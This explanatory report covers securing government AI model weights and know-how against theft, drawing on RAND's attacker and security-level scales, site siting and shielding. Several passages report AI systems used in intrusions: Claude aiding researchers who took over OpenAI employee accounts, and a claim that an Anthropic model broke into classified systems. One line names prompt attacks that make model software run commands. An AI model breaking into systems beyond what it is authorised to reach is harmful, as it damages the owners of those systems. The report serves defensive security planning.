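# Protecting a Government-Built AI from Theft and Reverse Engineering, on Earth or in Space

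## What there is to steal from a government AI

Protecting a government-built AI means keeping other states, criminals and the project's own staff from copying the system or learning how its builders made it. The work draws on computer security, physical protection of buildings and chips, and counter-intelligence, which means finding and stopping spies. It became a practical matter in the mid-2020s, when the United States began running leading commercial AI models on classified computers and American advisers began to call for a national project to build something stronger. Ideas for guarding such a system range from sealed buildings on Earth to computers in orbit or on the Moon. Whether any of them would work depends first on what the state has to guard, which is mostly information that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place.

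### The parts of an AI system

These systems are mostly large language models, programs that take in text (and often images) and reply with text. The core of each model is a very long list of numbers called weights. When someone types a question, the computer converts the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Running a finished model this way is called inference. The model must first be trained, which means a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights using an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. Engineers don't choose the individual weights, and researchers can only partly explain what any group of them does.

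The weights hold everything that training achieved, so RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, devoted a study to them. *Securing AI Model Weights* describes them as the point where all the costly ingredients of a model come together. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

For something so costly, the file is small. Take a model with one trillion weights, which engineers also call parameters, and store each as a 16-bit number:

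1 trillion × 16 bits = 16 trillion bits = 2 trillion bytes = 2 terabytes

A solid-state drive of that capacity can be as small as a stick of chewing gum. Engineers often round the weights to 8 or even 4 bits to make a model cheaper to run, which reduces its quality somewhat. The same model then takes up 1 terabyte at 8 bits, or half a terabyte at 4. Published descriptions of real models give similar sizes. RAND put the most capable models of 2024 at terabytes and expected them to grow, and VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described the weights of Anthropic's model Claude as a terabyte-sized file.

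Most of what accompanies the weights is even smaller. The architecture specifies how many layers the calculation has and which numbers are multiplied together. RAND considered it harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it and many more people need to know it. The training code is the software that turned raw data into weights. Fifty thousand lines of forty characters each would take up 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of the weights.

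Training data is bulkier (rumour put GPT-4's at more than 10 terabytes), but companies seldom have exclusive control of it because they scrape much of it from public websites or buy it from brokers. A government can also have data of its own. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the US military uses for targeting, as a store of data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web. A state that trains a model on records like these has to guard the records themselves. It also has to treat the model's weights as classified, since a language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data.

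A thief could also steal know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training itself, such as a better architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others are applied after the initial training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards the kind of answer that people rate highly. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it. The same insight may exist as code on a developer's hard drive, as a page of internal documentation and in the memories of a dozen researchers, and a thief can go after whichever is least protected. Experts at the study's workshop thought that some of the most important ideas in the field could leak through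 an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) identifies weights, proprietary algorithms and training data as central to an AI data centre's appeal to spies. A planner should add encryption keys to that list. A key is a random number, commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long, used to scramble and unscramble files. If the operator stores the weights in encrypted form, a thief who copies all 2 terabytes cannot use them without the 32-byte key. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), an investigation by the firm Gladstone AI, recounts that Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a key from Microsoft that opened sensitive encrypted data on its cloud servers.

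Chips also matter because a processor needs the model's weights in readable form to multiply by them, so encrypting the stored file does not by itself protect a model in use. The staff are both an asset and a risk, because people who have trained one frontier model (one at the leading edge of its time) can help someone else train the next.

### Theft, copying and reverse engineering

Public discussion often confuses theft, copying and reverse engineering. Theft means taking protected material without permission. Harris and Harris cite the former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms. Copying means making another working instance of a model from its files. After one of Meta's language models leaked online in 2023, people outside the company could run it. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing Meta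 and the French company Mistral. Reverse engineering means working out how a product was made by studying the product or its behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Outsiders could notice the idea and reproduce it.

A locked building helps prevent theft, but it does little to stop a rival from studying a model's public answers or using them to train another model (distillation). A spy service that steals the weights can run a copy and then reverse-engineer it at leisure. The theft can also expose some of the know-how behind the model. RAND thought that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

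The theft of an AI model differs from the loss of a bomb or an aircraft in two ways. First, the state that owns the model may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place and keeps working after someone copies it. Unless a log or an alarm revealed the transfer, the state may learn of it only when a rival's abilities jump, or never, and it cannot adjust its plans for a loss it doesn't know about. Second, it cannot get the copy back.

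The other difference is that a thief can use stolen weights without understanding them. A country that captures a foreign fighter jet has to learn how to cast the turbine blades and write the flight software before it can build more. If it steals weights, it can run the file on as many machines as it can supply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a thief can use a stolen weight file at once, with no further research. The thief can also retrain the model a little (fine-tuning) for purposes its makers would have refused, and RAND noted that whoever holds the weights can misuse a model without restriction or monitoring.

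A stolen copy of the weights becomes outdated as the owner improves the original, and a thief who cannot make similar improvements has to steal again to keep up. A better training technique, once stolen, can improve every later model the thief builds. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge some insights to be strategically more valuable than any single set of weights.

### What a thief still needs

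According to RAND, someone with stolen weights needs only the model's architecture, which the file itself may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. Running a model is cheap compared with training one. In 2024, RAND estimated the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or nearly 12 trillion words. Prices and models have changed since, but a gap this large is why a thief would rather run a stolen model than train a new one.

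Although each word costs little to produce, an ordinary laptop can't run such a model, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of the chips that use them. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of it, the 2-terabyte model above fills twenty chips, and the work in progress needs still more room. A criminal gang could probably rent or buy enough chips to run one copy for a limited number of users, while a state with large data centres could run thousands of copies. This difference matters because much of the expected military and scientific value of advanced AI comes from running many copies at once. Harris and Harris, for example, foresee millions of AI agents doing research simultaneously.

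Computing power limits what a thief can do with stolen weights, but the limit is weakest for the thieves a government fears most. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, expect China to offset American export controls on advanced chips in part by using older chips in larger numbers and more efficiently.

A stolen insight takes more resources to use, because its new owner needs the chips, data and engineers to train a model with it, but it can reduce the computing power required. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer two years behind who obtained all the missing methods could reach the same level with about an eighth of the computing power (three halvings). A group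 too poor to use an insight can still sell it to a richer group.

Good methods helped the Chinese company DeepSeek do more with its budget, but it still needed a great many chips. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, a fraction of what American rivals were spending for similar results on several tests. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

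### What "government-built" can mean

A state can acquire an AI in several ways, and what it has to guard depends on which it uses. If it trains a model in its own laboratory, with its own employees and machines, it controls every copy of the weights, code and notes, and is solely responsible for protecting them. If it nationalises the companies that build AI, it acquires their staff and methods but also inherits the results of their past security failures, including any secrets that spies have already stolen.

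A government might instead run a company's model on classified computers, as the United States has done. In August 2025 the NNSA (2025), which is in charge of American nuclear weapons, announced that the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's latest o-series reasoning models. Los Alamos had moved the machine to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share it for work that includes studying how plutonium ages and developing safeguards against biological threats. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. With 100 gigabytes of memory each, they could together hold 128 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

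A nuclear weapons laboratory guards the OpenAI weights on Venado, but OpenAI also has a copy. A spy who wants the weights will pick whichever site is easier to breach. Only the government has the secret data, the questions that weapons scientists type in, and any version of the model it has tuned for itself. A government in this position can protect those things by its own efforts, but the safety of the original weights also depends on the company's security.

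The US military is in the same position on a larger scale. Toh and Mullins find that it mostly rents its AI, and note that Anthropic's models were the first on its classified networks. In February 2026 the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to loosen limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael called reliance on a single model a mistake and wanted several. Having several is sensible insurance against a supplier falling behind or getting into a dispute with the Pentagon, but it also means that several companies hold originals of the models the Pentagon uses.

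The largest civilian programme, the Genesis Mission, follows a similar pattern. The White House launched it in November 2025 to double scientific productivity within a decade through AI, with the Department of Energy in the lead (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) briefly describes it as a scientific "platform". The first-year cohort has 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Technology companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, Wilkinson reported in October (2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). In early December, Dille wrote that the department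 was already deploying AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, across the national laboratories (2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*).

All this is a government using AI on a large scale, with heavy support from the companies that make it, which is some way short of a state laboratory training its own frontier model. Public announcements cannot settle what any state is doing in secret, and a government that took the security of such a project seriously would not announce it. The American pattern is also not a guide to what other governments do. In 2025 Harris and Harris put China's announced spending on AI infrastructure at about $250 billion, adjusted for purchasing power, and thought it could be the first decisive move in a nationally coordinated strategy.

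### The proposals for a state project

The best-known forecast of a full state project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. It predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The AI companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, without being nationalised outright, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. At the end of 2026 the companies are still separate, competing suppliers, and the forecast has a year or two left to come true.

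The risk of theft is a major part of Aschenbrenner's argument for a government AI project. Aschenbrenner argues that if China made stealing the weights its intelligence service's top priority, no private company could prevent it alone, because the necessary measures (extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical defence of the data centres) require help from intelligence agencies. This is a good argument for government help with security but a weaker one for a government project, since agencies could in principle vet a private company's staff and guard its buildings. Aschenbrenner also has other reasons for wanting the state in charge, above all the chain of command over something so powerful, but admits to having no confidence that a government would handle the crisis competently.

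In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In April 2025 Harris and Harris published a study of how such a project might work, based on interviews with more than a hundred specialists. They left open whether the state should nationalise the companies or contract with them, but were firm that it needs a new data centre with security designed in from the start, because security cannot be added later and the essential equipment takes years to obtain. They also wrote that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that, according to insiders, foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The insiders are anonymous and parts of the study are redacted, so outsiders cannot check the claim about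 stolen weights. The cases the study does document, such as those of the Google engineer and the Microsoft key, involve capable thieves taking trade secrets and cloud data, but do not show that anyone has taken a frontier model's weights.

Chessen and Martell (Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer) call using the Manhattan Project as a model for AGI a strategic mistake. The bomb project was secret, military and had a single use, whereas they expect AGI to be useful almost everywhere, so the country that spreads it best through its economy would gain most. They prefer the Apollo programme as a model, which was public and civilian and took a similar share of national output each year, about 0.4 percent, or $100 billion today. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) criticises the wider comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Gibbons argues that a nuclear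 launch kills directly, on one leader's order, while the harm from an AI model comes later, through the many people who misuse it after its release. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to single individuals.

The comparison also misleads about theft. Soviet spies stole designs from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plants to make the plutonium. A large state that stole an AI's weights could run them on computers it already has for other purposes.

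Whether governments should own AI is still disputed. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that oligarchs should not hold what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer had argued against government control that June in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, saying that every technological revolution brings the same calls for central management in the name of safety and jobs. Toh and Mullins want the state to rebuild its own capacity, especially over data, while continuing to buy commercial models.

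Chessen and Martell think that trying to keep knowledge of AGI secret would probably fail and slow American progress. Their open, civilian programme would still spend heavily on security research, because they expected the cost of training one model to reach perhaps $100 billion by 2027 and wanted to protect anything that expensive from theft.

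## Choosing the attacker to plan for

The cost of protecting a model depends mainly on who might try to steal it. Good passwords and prompt software updates will keep out a hobbyist with a downloaded hacking tool. A foreign intelligence service can also bribe an engineer, tamper with a shipment of servers or send burglars. Defending against these methods is expensive and slows down everyone who works at the site, so a planner has to decide early which attacker to build for.

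The most widely used scales for this decision come from RAND (2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, security staff at leading AI companies and two authorities on insider threats. They sorted attackers into five classes, listed the ways they might reach a model's weights and estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method. They then used those estimates to work out which defences a site would need.

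### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each class describes the resources behind a single operation, because the same state can spend much more on attacking one target than another.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
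| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agencies on standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few top priorities |

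The budget covers only the operation. An OC5 team can also use infrastructure and access that its state has built up over decades, along with legal cover and the means to intercept communications. Analysts often judge a system's security by what a break-in would cost, for example $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over a computer through its Chrome browser. RAND says this is misleading for state attackers, because an agency that already has such a tool can reuse it at very little cost.

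Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3, which also covers criminal syndicates. A senior researcher who decides to steal the AI has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but already has a login and a reason to be in the building. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

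RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine families. Four families are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing login details, breaking the system that checks logins, and bypassing that system, perhaps by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as a prompt that tricks the model's software into running a command. The other four are eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks, physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence (bribing, blackmailing or planting staff). RAND found real cases of the vast majority of the 38 methods.

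The experts then estimated the chance that one operation would succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. "Success" here means getting closer to the weights, which may still lie behind other barriers. The estimates also allow for whether an attacker would accept the risk and expense. The scores for physical intrusion in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* rise like this:

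| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a portable device | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Reaching sensitive machines directly | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Reaching devices kept elsewhere | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Evading physical access controls | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
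| Defeating protections built into hardware | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Military takeover | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% |

Even an amateur has some chance of planting a device, since anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a computer. A criminal gang or an insider is likely to succeed at planting one, and has about an even chance of reaching a sensitive machine. A gang is unlikely to get past locks and badge readers, while an ordinary intelligence operation has an even chance and a top-priority one (OC5) is very likely to succeed. An armed break-in is more likely than not to work only at OC5.

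The other families show the same rise. Across all 38 methods, the experts gave OC1 and OC2 an over 80 percent chance of success with none, OC3 with two, OC4 with nine and OC5 with twenty. By the published scores, nine methods are feasible only for states (RAND's text counts eight). Six of those nine involve people acting in person: the last four rows of the table, planting a job candidate, and putting pressure on the organisation as a whole. A skilled criminal gang can already do much of the hacking that a state can, so a government that strengthens only its network leaves out much of what makes a state more dangerous.

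These odds are also for a single operation. An attacker with a 30 percent chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed burglary puts the guards on alert. But RAND thought that the top states could each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so a defender cannot count on facing only one.

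The figures are least reliable for the most capable attackers, where a government most needs them. RAND's experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed considerably about OC4 and OC5, especially on whether states hold large stocks of zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about) and on spying through a machine's stray signals. RAND suspected that its estimates of the threat were too low. Most long-running state intrusions last for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know about never become public.

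### Five levels of security

The matching scale of defences runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the matching attacker has more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with the method that defence counters, then adjusted the lists with the experts.

SL1 is what a company gets from modern cloud services and sensible settings, such as two-step logins and access logs. SL2 is meant to stop most opportunistic professional attackers. It requires outside security reviews and keeping the weights on a few monitored servers and off employees' laptops. It is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks at that level.

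SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Few people have access to the weights, and those who do must go through software that makes copying difficult. The organisation hires an elite outside team to attack its defences, monitors its suppliers, including the makers of its air conditioners, and sets up two independent layers of security so that a single failure does not let an attacker in. The designers must also assume that the attacker knows something they don't.

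SL4 is for standard operations by intelligence agencies. It requires isolating the stored weights, using hardware to limit how fast data can leave, banning personal devices near the machines, and using confidential computing where chips support it. SL5 is for OC5, and even at that level RAND aims only for a plausible case that the system would withstand most top-priority operations. A later project, the SL5 Standard, gives more detailed requirements for that level.

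RAND offered these lists as a starting point for security teams and said they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. People now use them to grade companies, but a grade such as "just below SL3" is only approximate.

### Why a government should plan for OC5

States carry out only a handful of OC5 operations, so most organisations will never face one. But a rival would probably use one of them on a government's most valuable AI. An OC5 operation can cost up to $1 billion, which is 1 percent of the $100 billion that Chessen and Martell expected a developer to spend on training one model. At $1 billion, the thief would break even with a one-in-ten chance of success, even if it valued the stolen copy at only a tenth of the training cost.

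Planning only for OC4 is also risky because the attacker can escalate. A state that fails with a hundred people and $10 million can try again with a thousand people and $1 billion. The defender often can't respond in time, because security is hard to add to a finished building.

The main objection is the burden on the people building the AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protection at the top two levels to change how a whole organisation works, through sealed workrooms, government-style vetting and limits on where researchers may travel and whom they may talk to. A project that works more slowly may lose the lead it wanted to protect. Not all assets need the same protection, either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that an organisation might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its algorithmic insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights.

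That is a reason to reserve SL5 for the models that need it. A model that gives its owner a military or scientific lead over every other state needs SL5, but an assistant that summarises unclassified documents does not, particularly if a company sells the same model to the public. The government should decide whether a model needs SL5 before training begins, while it can still choose the building.

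### What current defences can stop

The companies that make today's leading models are not near that level. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newspaper's sources, two people familiar with the matter, put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought they could do much more and should be required to.

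Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, since an outsider can miss undisclosed defences as well as holes. But Anthropic had already conceded the main finding. Faisal recounts that in a risk report that August, the company wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it had released in 2025. It described sophisticated insiders, and states attacking with chains of new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It also wrote that no frontier developer was secure enough, and that it was investing heavily to improve.

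A small group had already shown how far outsiders could get into OpenAI. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron used two critical flaws in succession to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July 2026, by their own account in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). According to The Hacker News (2026), three researchers, helped by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, first exploited a bug in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum and then a weakness in the company's own login system. They took over several employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and from there reached an internal code repository. They told CBS News that it took "less than 72 hours" (*AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, 2026).

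Hacktron was doing security research, not stealing for a rival. A code repository may hold algorithmic insights, but it is not the weights, which may have several more barriers around them. Still, three people working for three days put in nine person-days, less than the several weeks of one person's work that RAND allows for OC2, and an SL3 system should easily stop an attack of that size.

Part of the explanation may be that Claude did much of the work. RAND measured attackers in people, months and dollars in 2024, when hacking teams still consisted of people. If a model can now do the work of dozens of specialists, a criminal gang can run the digital half of an operation that used to require an intelligence agency. The gang still lacks the agency's burglars, informants and access to telephone networks. Planners should therefore treat RAND's hacking scores as too low for the weaker attackers,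 while its scores for physical intrusion have probably stayed more accurate.

The estimate for encryption may also need updating. In 2024 the experts gave even OC5 only a 40 to 60 percent chance of exploiting a weakness in the encryption or authentication that controls access to a system. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Anyone who stole them could in theory read large amounts of secret Western data, which gives foreign intelligence services another reason to target the companies.

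### Whether anyone has already stolen weights

If the defences are this weak, states may already have stolen the weights of leading models. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but the insiders who spoke to Harris and Harris had said that foreign states were regularly stealing weights.

A lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. A spy service has no reason to announce a theft, and a company that notices one may keep quiet for the sake of its investors and customers. OpenAI kept quiet about a smaller loss in 2023, when, according to CryptoSlate, someone got into its internal messaging system and stole details of how it designed its technology. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement, because they believed the attacker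 was a private individual and no customer data was involved. The *New York Times* made the theft public more than a year later.

No such theft has become public, which is some evidence against the word "regularly". Repeated thefts from several companies would give investigators, defectors and rival spy services many chances to expose at least one. The insiders may have been passing on rumours, although their claim is plausible given the limits of an SL3 company's defences.

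The reviews and Anthropic's own report indicate that a capable state could steal a model from a company, so a planner does not need to settle whether one already has.

### Whether a government would do better

A government has powers that no company can match. It can check a recruit's foreign contacts against intelligence files before granting a security clearance, and it can prosecute someone who takes classified work home. Its armed guards at nuclear weapons sites may use deadly force. Its counter-intelligence officers may learn from a source inside a foreign spy service that the service has a stolen model, even when the victim's own logs contain no sign of the theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some measures at the top two levels may be impossible without government help.

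A government that would bear the whole loss from a theft or sabotage also has a stronger motive than a company to pay for security. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies spend too little on security because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm, and because a company that spends heavily falls behind competitors that don't. Nevo's example is a hidden flaw, planted by a foreign state for use in a future war, that does the company no harm in peacetime. Google DeepMind's published plan at the time was to use SL2, which does not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

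The record of government agencies is less reassuring. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers over a network. The group released it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting hospitals across England. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack. The public still does not know who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

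The NSA's loss of its hacking tools is close to what a government AI project has to prevent. The NSA had cleared staff, guarded buildings, classified networks and some of the best hackers in the world, and it still lost files that anyone could copy and use at once. A model's weights should be somewhat easier to protect, because a government can keep them in one building, while the NSA had to send its tools out to foreign computers to use them. Terabytes of weights are also harder to smuggle out than a small program. But the NSA is not the only case, and RAND lists serious breaches at several American intelligence agencies and at nuclear power plants.

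More recently, in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that an Anthropic AI model had broken into classified systems within hours. Some experts doubt it. The task would have been far easier if the model started with a user's login inside a classified network than if it had to get in from outside. Even the easier version would matter to a planner, because an insider or a planted device could give a hostile model the same access. Until more details come out, the account is a good reason to test classified networks with the strongest models available, but not proof that those networks are less secure than the AI companies' own.

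A government is therefore better placed to reach SL5, but moving a model onto an existing classified network would not achieve it. Venado and similar machines may well be safer than a company's servers against criminals and ordinary spies. But Nevo thinks no existing facility or security plan, public or private, can make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state.

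### How long SL5 would take

Nevo estimates that if American security depended on such protection tomorrow, the country would still be "years away" from having it. The essay proposes a national sprint of roughly two to three years, coordinated by the White House, to develop the missing pieces. Government researchers would find ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that critical programs do what their designers intended. Agencies would share anti-tamper technology they have kept to themselves, trace the origin of chips and other parts, and develop vetting for AI staff, with the rules at nuclear plants as a precedent. The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would build small prototype sites and then full data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and run them with private partners.

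Nevo wants the tools ready even if nobody uses all of them immediately, so that the country can raise its security quickly if a model turns out to be dangerous or strategically important. This partly answers the complaint that security slows progress, because developing security tools does not force anyone to use them. The approach helps less with the buildings, which a government cannot construct quickly in an emergency.

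A more limited site could come sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that operators could use proven technology to build highly secure sites for running finished models today. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access, which rules out most commercial uses but may suit a national security agency with few users. Training is harder to confine this way because researchers keep changing the code and need to observe the results. Nevo's prototypes would also run models rather than train them from scratch.

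These estimates are compatible because one is for a sealed machine that answers questions, and the other is for a full-scale site and a whole industry's worth of tools. A government could protect a finished model fairly soon but would have to wait years for an equally secure place to build the next one. A sprint that began in January 2027 and stayed on schedule would end between January 2029 and January 2030, after the date by which Aschenbrenner expects a government project to exist.

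## Building the site and cutting it off from outside networks

### Choosing a location

A state that worries about other states should keep its best model on its own territory, because a host country controls the land, the grid and the police around a foreign site. At home, the state can build in a city, on a remote military base or underground. The main reason to build abroad is a shortage of electricity. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* explains that training the most advanced models takes huge clusters of chips that use vast amounts of power and need elaborate cooling. Few places have hundreds of megawatts to spare.

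A city is convenient for the staff because many leading AI researchers already live in or near a few large ones, and police, hospitals and repair firms are close by. But a city also makes spying easier. Spies can rent the office next door, park a van outside or follow an engineer to a bar without attracting attention, and guards can't close a public street every time a truck stops on it.

A remote base is easier to guard. The armed forces can put the outer fence a kilometre or more from the building, patrol the land in between and stop anyone who enters it. Distance also weakens the radio signals that computers give off. In open air their power falls with the square of the distance, so a listener 1 kilometre away receives 10,000 times less power than one 10 metres away. The main drawback is recruitment, because researchers with well-paid offers elsewhere may refuse to move to a desert. Power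 lines and water pipes also run for kilometres outside the fence, where a saboteur can reach them, so the base needs its own generators and water reserves. Isolation also does little against a spy on the staff. The Manhattan Project chose Los Alamos partly for its remoteness, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked there, still passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

Deep rock stops most bombs and nearly all radio signals, and a tunnel has few entrances to guard. The difficulty underground is heat, because computers turn almost all their electricity into it. Warming a kilogram of water by 10 °C takes about 42 kilojoules, so a 100-megawatt site that cools its machines this way needs:

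100,000 kilojoules per second ÷ 42 kilojoules per kilogram ≈ 2,400 kilograms of water per second

The operator then has to cool that water at the surface, in towers or ponds that are visible to satellites and exposed to drone attack. A machine the size of Venado is much easier to bury. Its 2,560 chips draw up to about a kilowatt each, for a total of less than 3 megawatts, and about 60 kilograms of water per second would carry the heat away. A tunnel therefore suits a computer that runs a finished model better than one that trains a frontier model.

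A state can also combine these options. It could train on a base with its own power station, run finished models under a mountain, and let researchers work from a sealed office in a city while the weights stay on the base. The office would then need a long cable to the base, and the state would have to protect that cable too.

### Walls, doors and shielding

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public requirements for such a site in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on about a hundred specialists, including security engineers from the leading AI companies. The group wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, so this first draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare. It addresses companies, but a government could use most of it.

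Thiergart and colleagues start their building requirements from the rules that American intelligence agencies apply to rooms where people handle top-level secrets. Any computer with a network path to the protected information has to be inside a "Red Zone". The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, thick enough to stop people outside from overhearing conversations. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must block light and radio signals. Pipes, cables and air ducts need protection where they pass through the wall, because someone could climb in through a duct or overhear conversations through it.

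People enter through a mantrap, a small chamber with two doors that can't both be open at once, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. At least two people with the highest level of staff clearance must be present at all times. Guards must arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm if staff lock the secret material in approved containers before leaving, and within 5 minutes if they don't. A running server can't be locked in a container overnight, so a data centre would presumably need the faster response, and therefore guards on site.

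The currents in a computer switch on and off billions of times a second, giving off faint radio waves and causing small fluctuations in the power supply. Someone with a good antenna or a tap on the power line can sometimes use these signals to work out what the machine is doing. Governments call the defences against this TEMPEST. Thiergart and colleagues want metal shielding around the whole Red Zone, separate equipment to smooth its power supply, and no wireless devices inside. They also want the computers that handle the most sensitive weights kept in shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion, compared with a factor of 10,000 for the fence a kilometre away.

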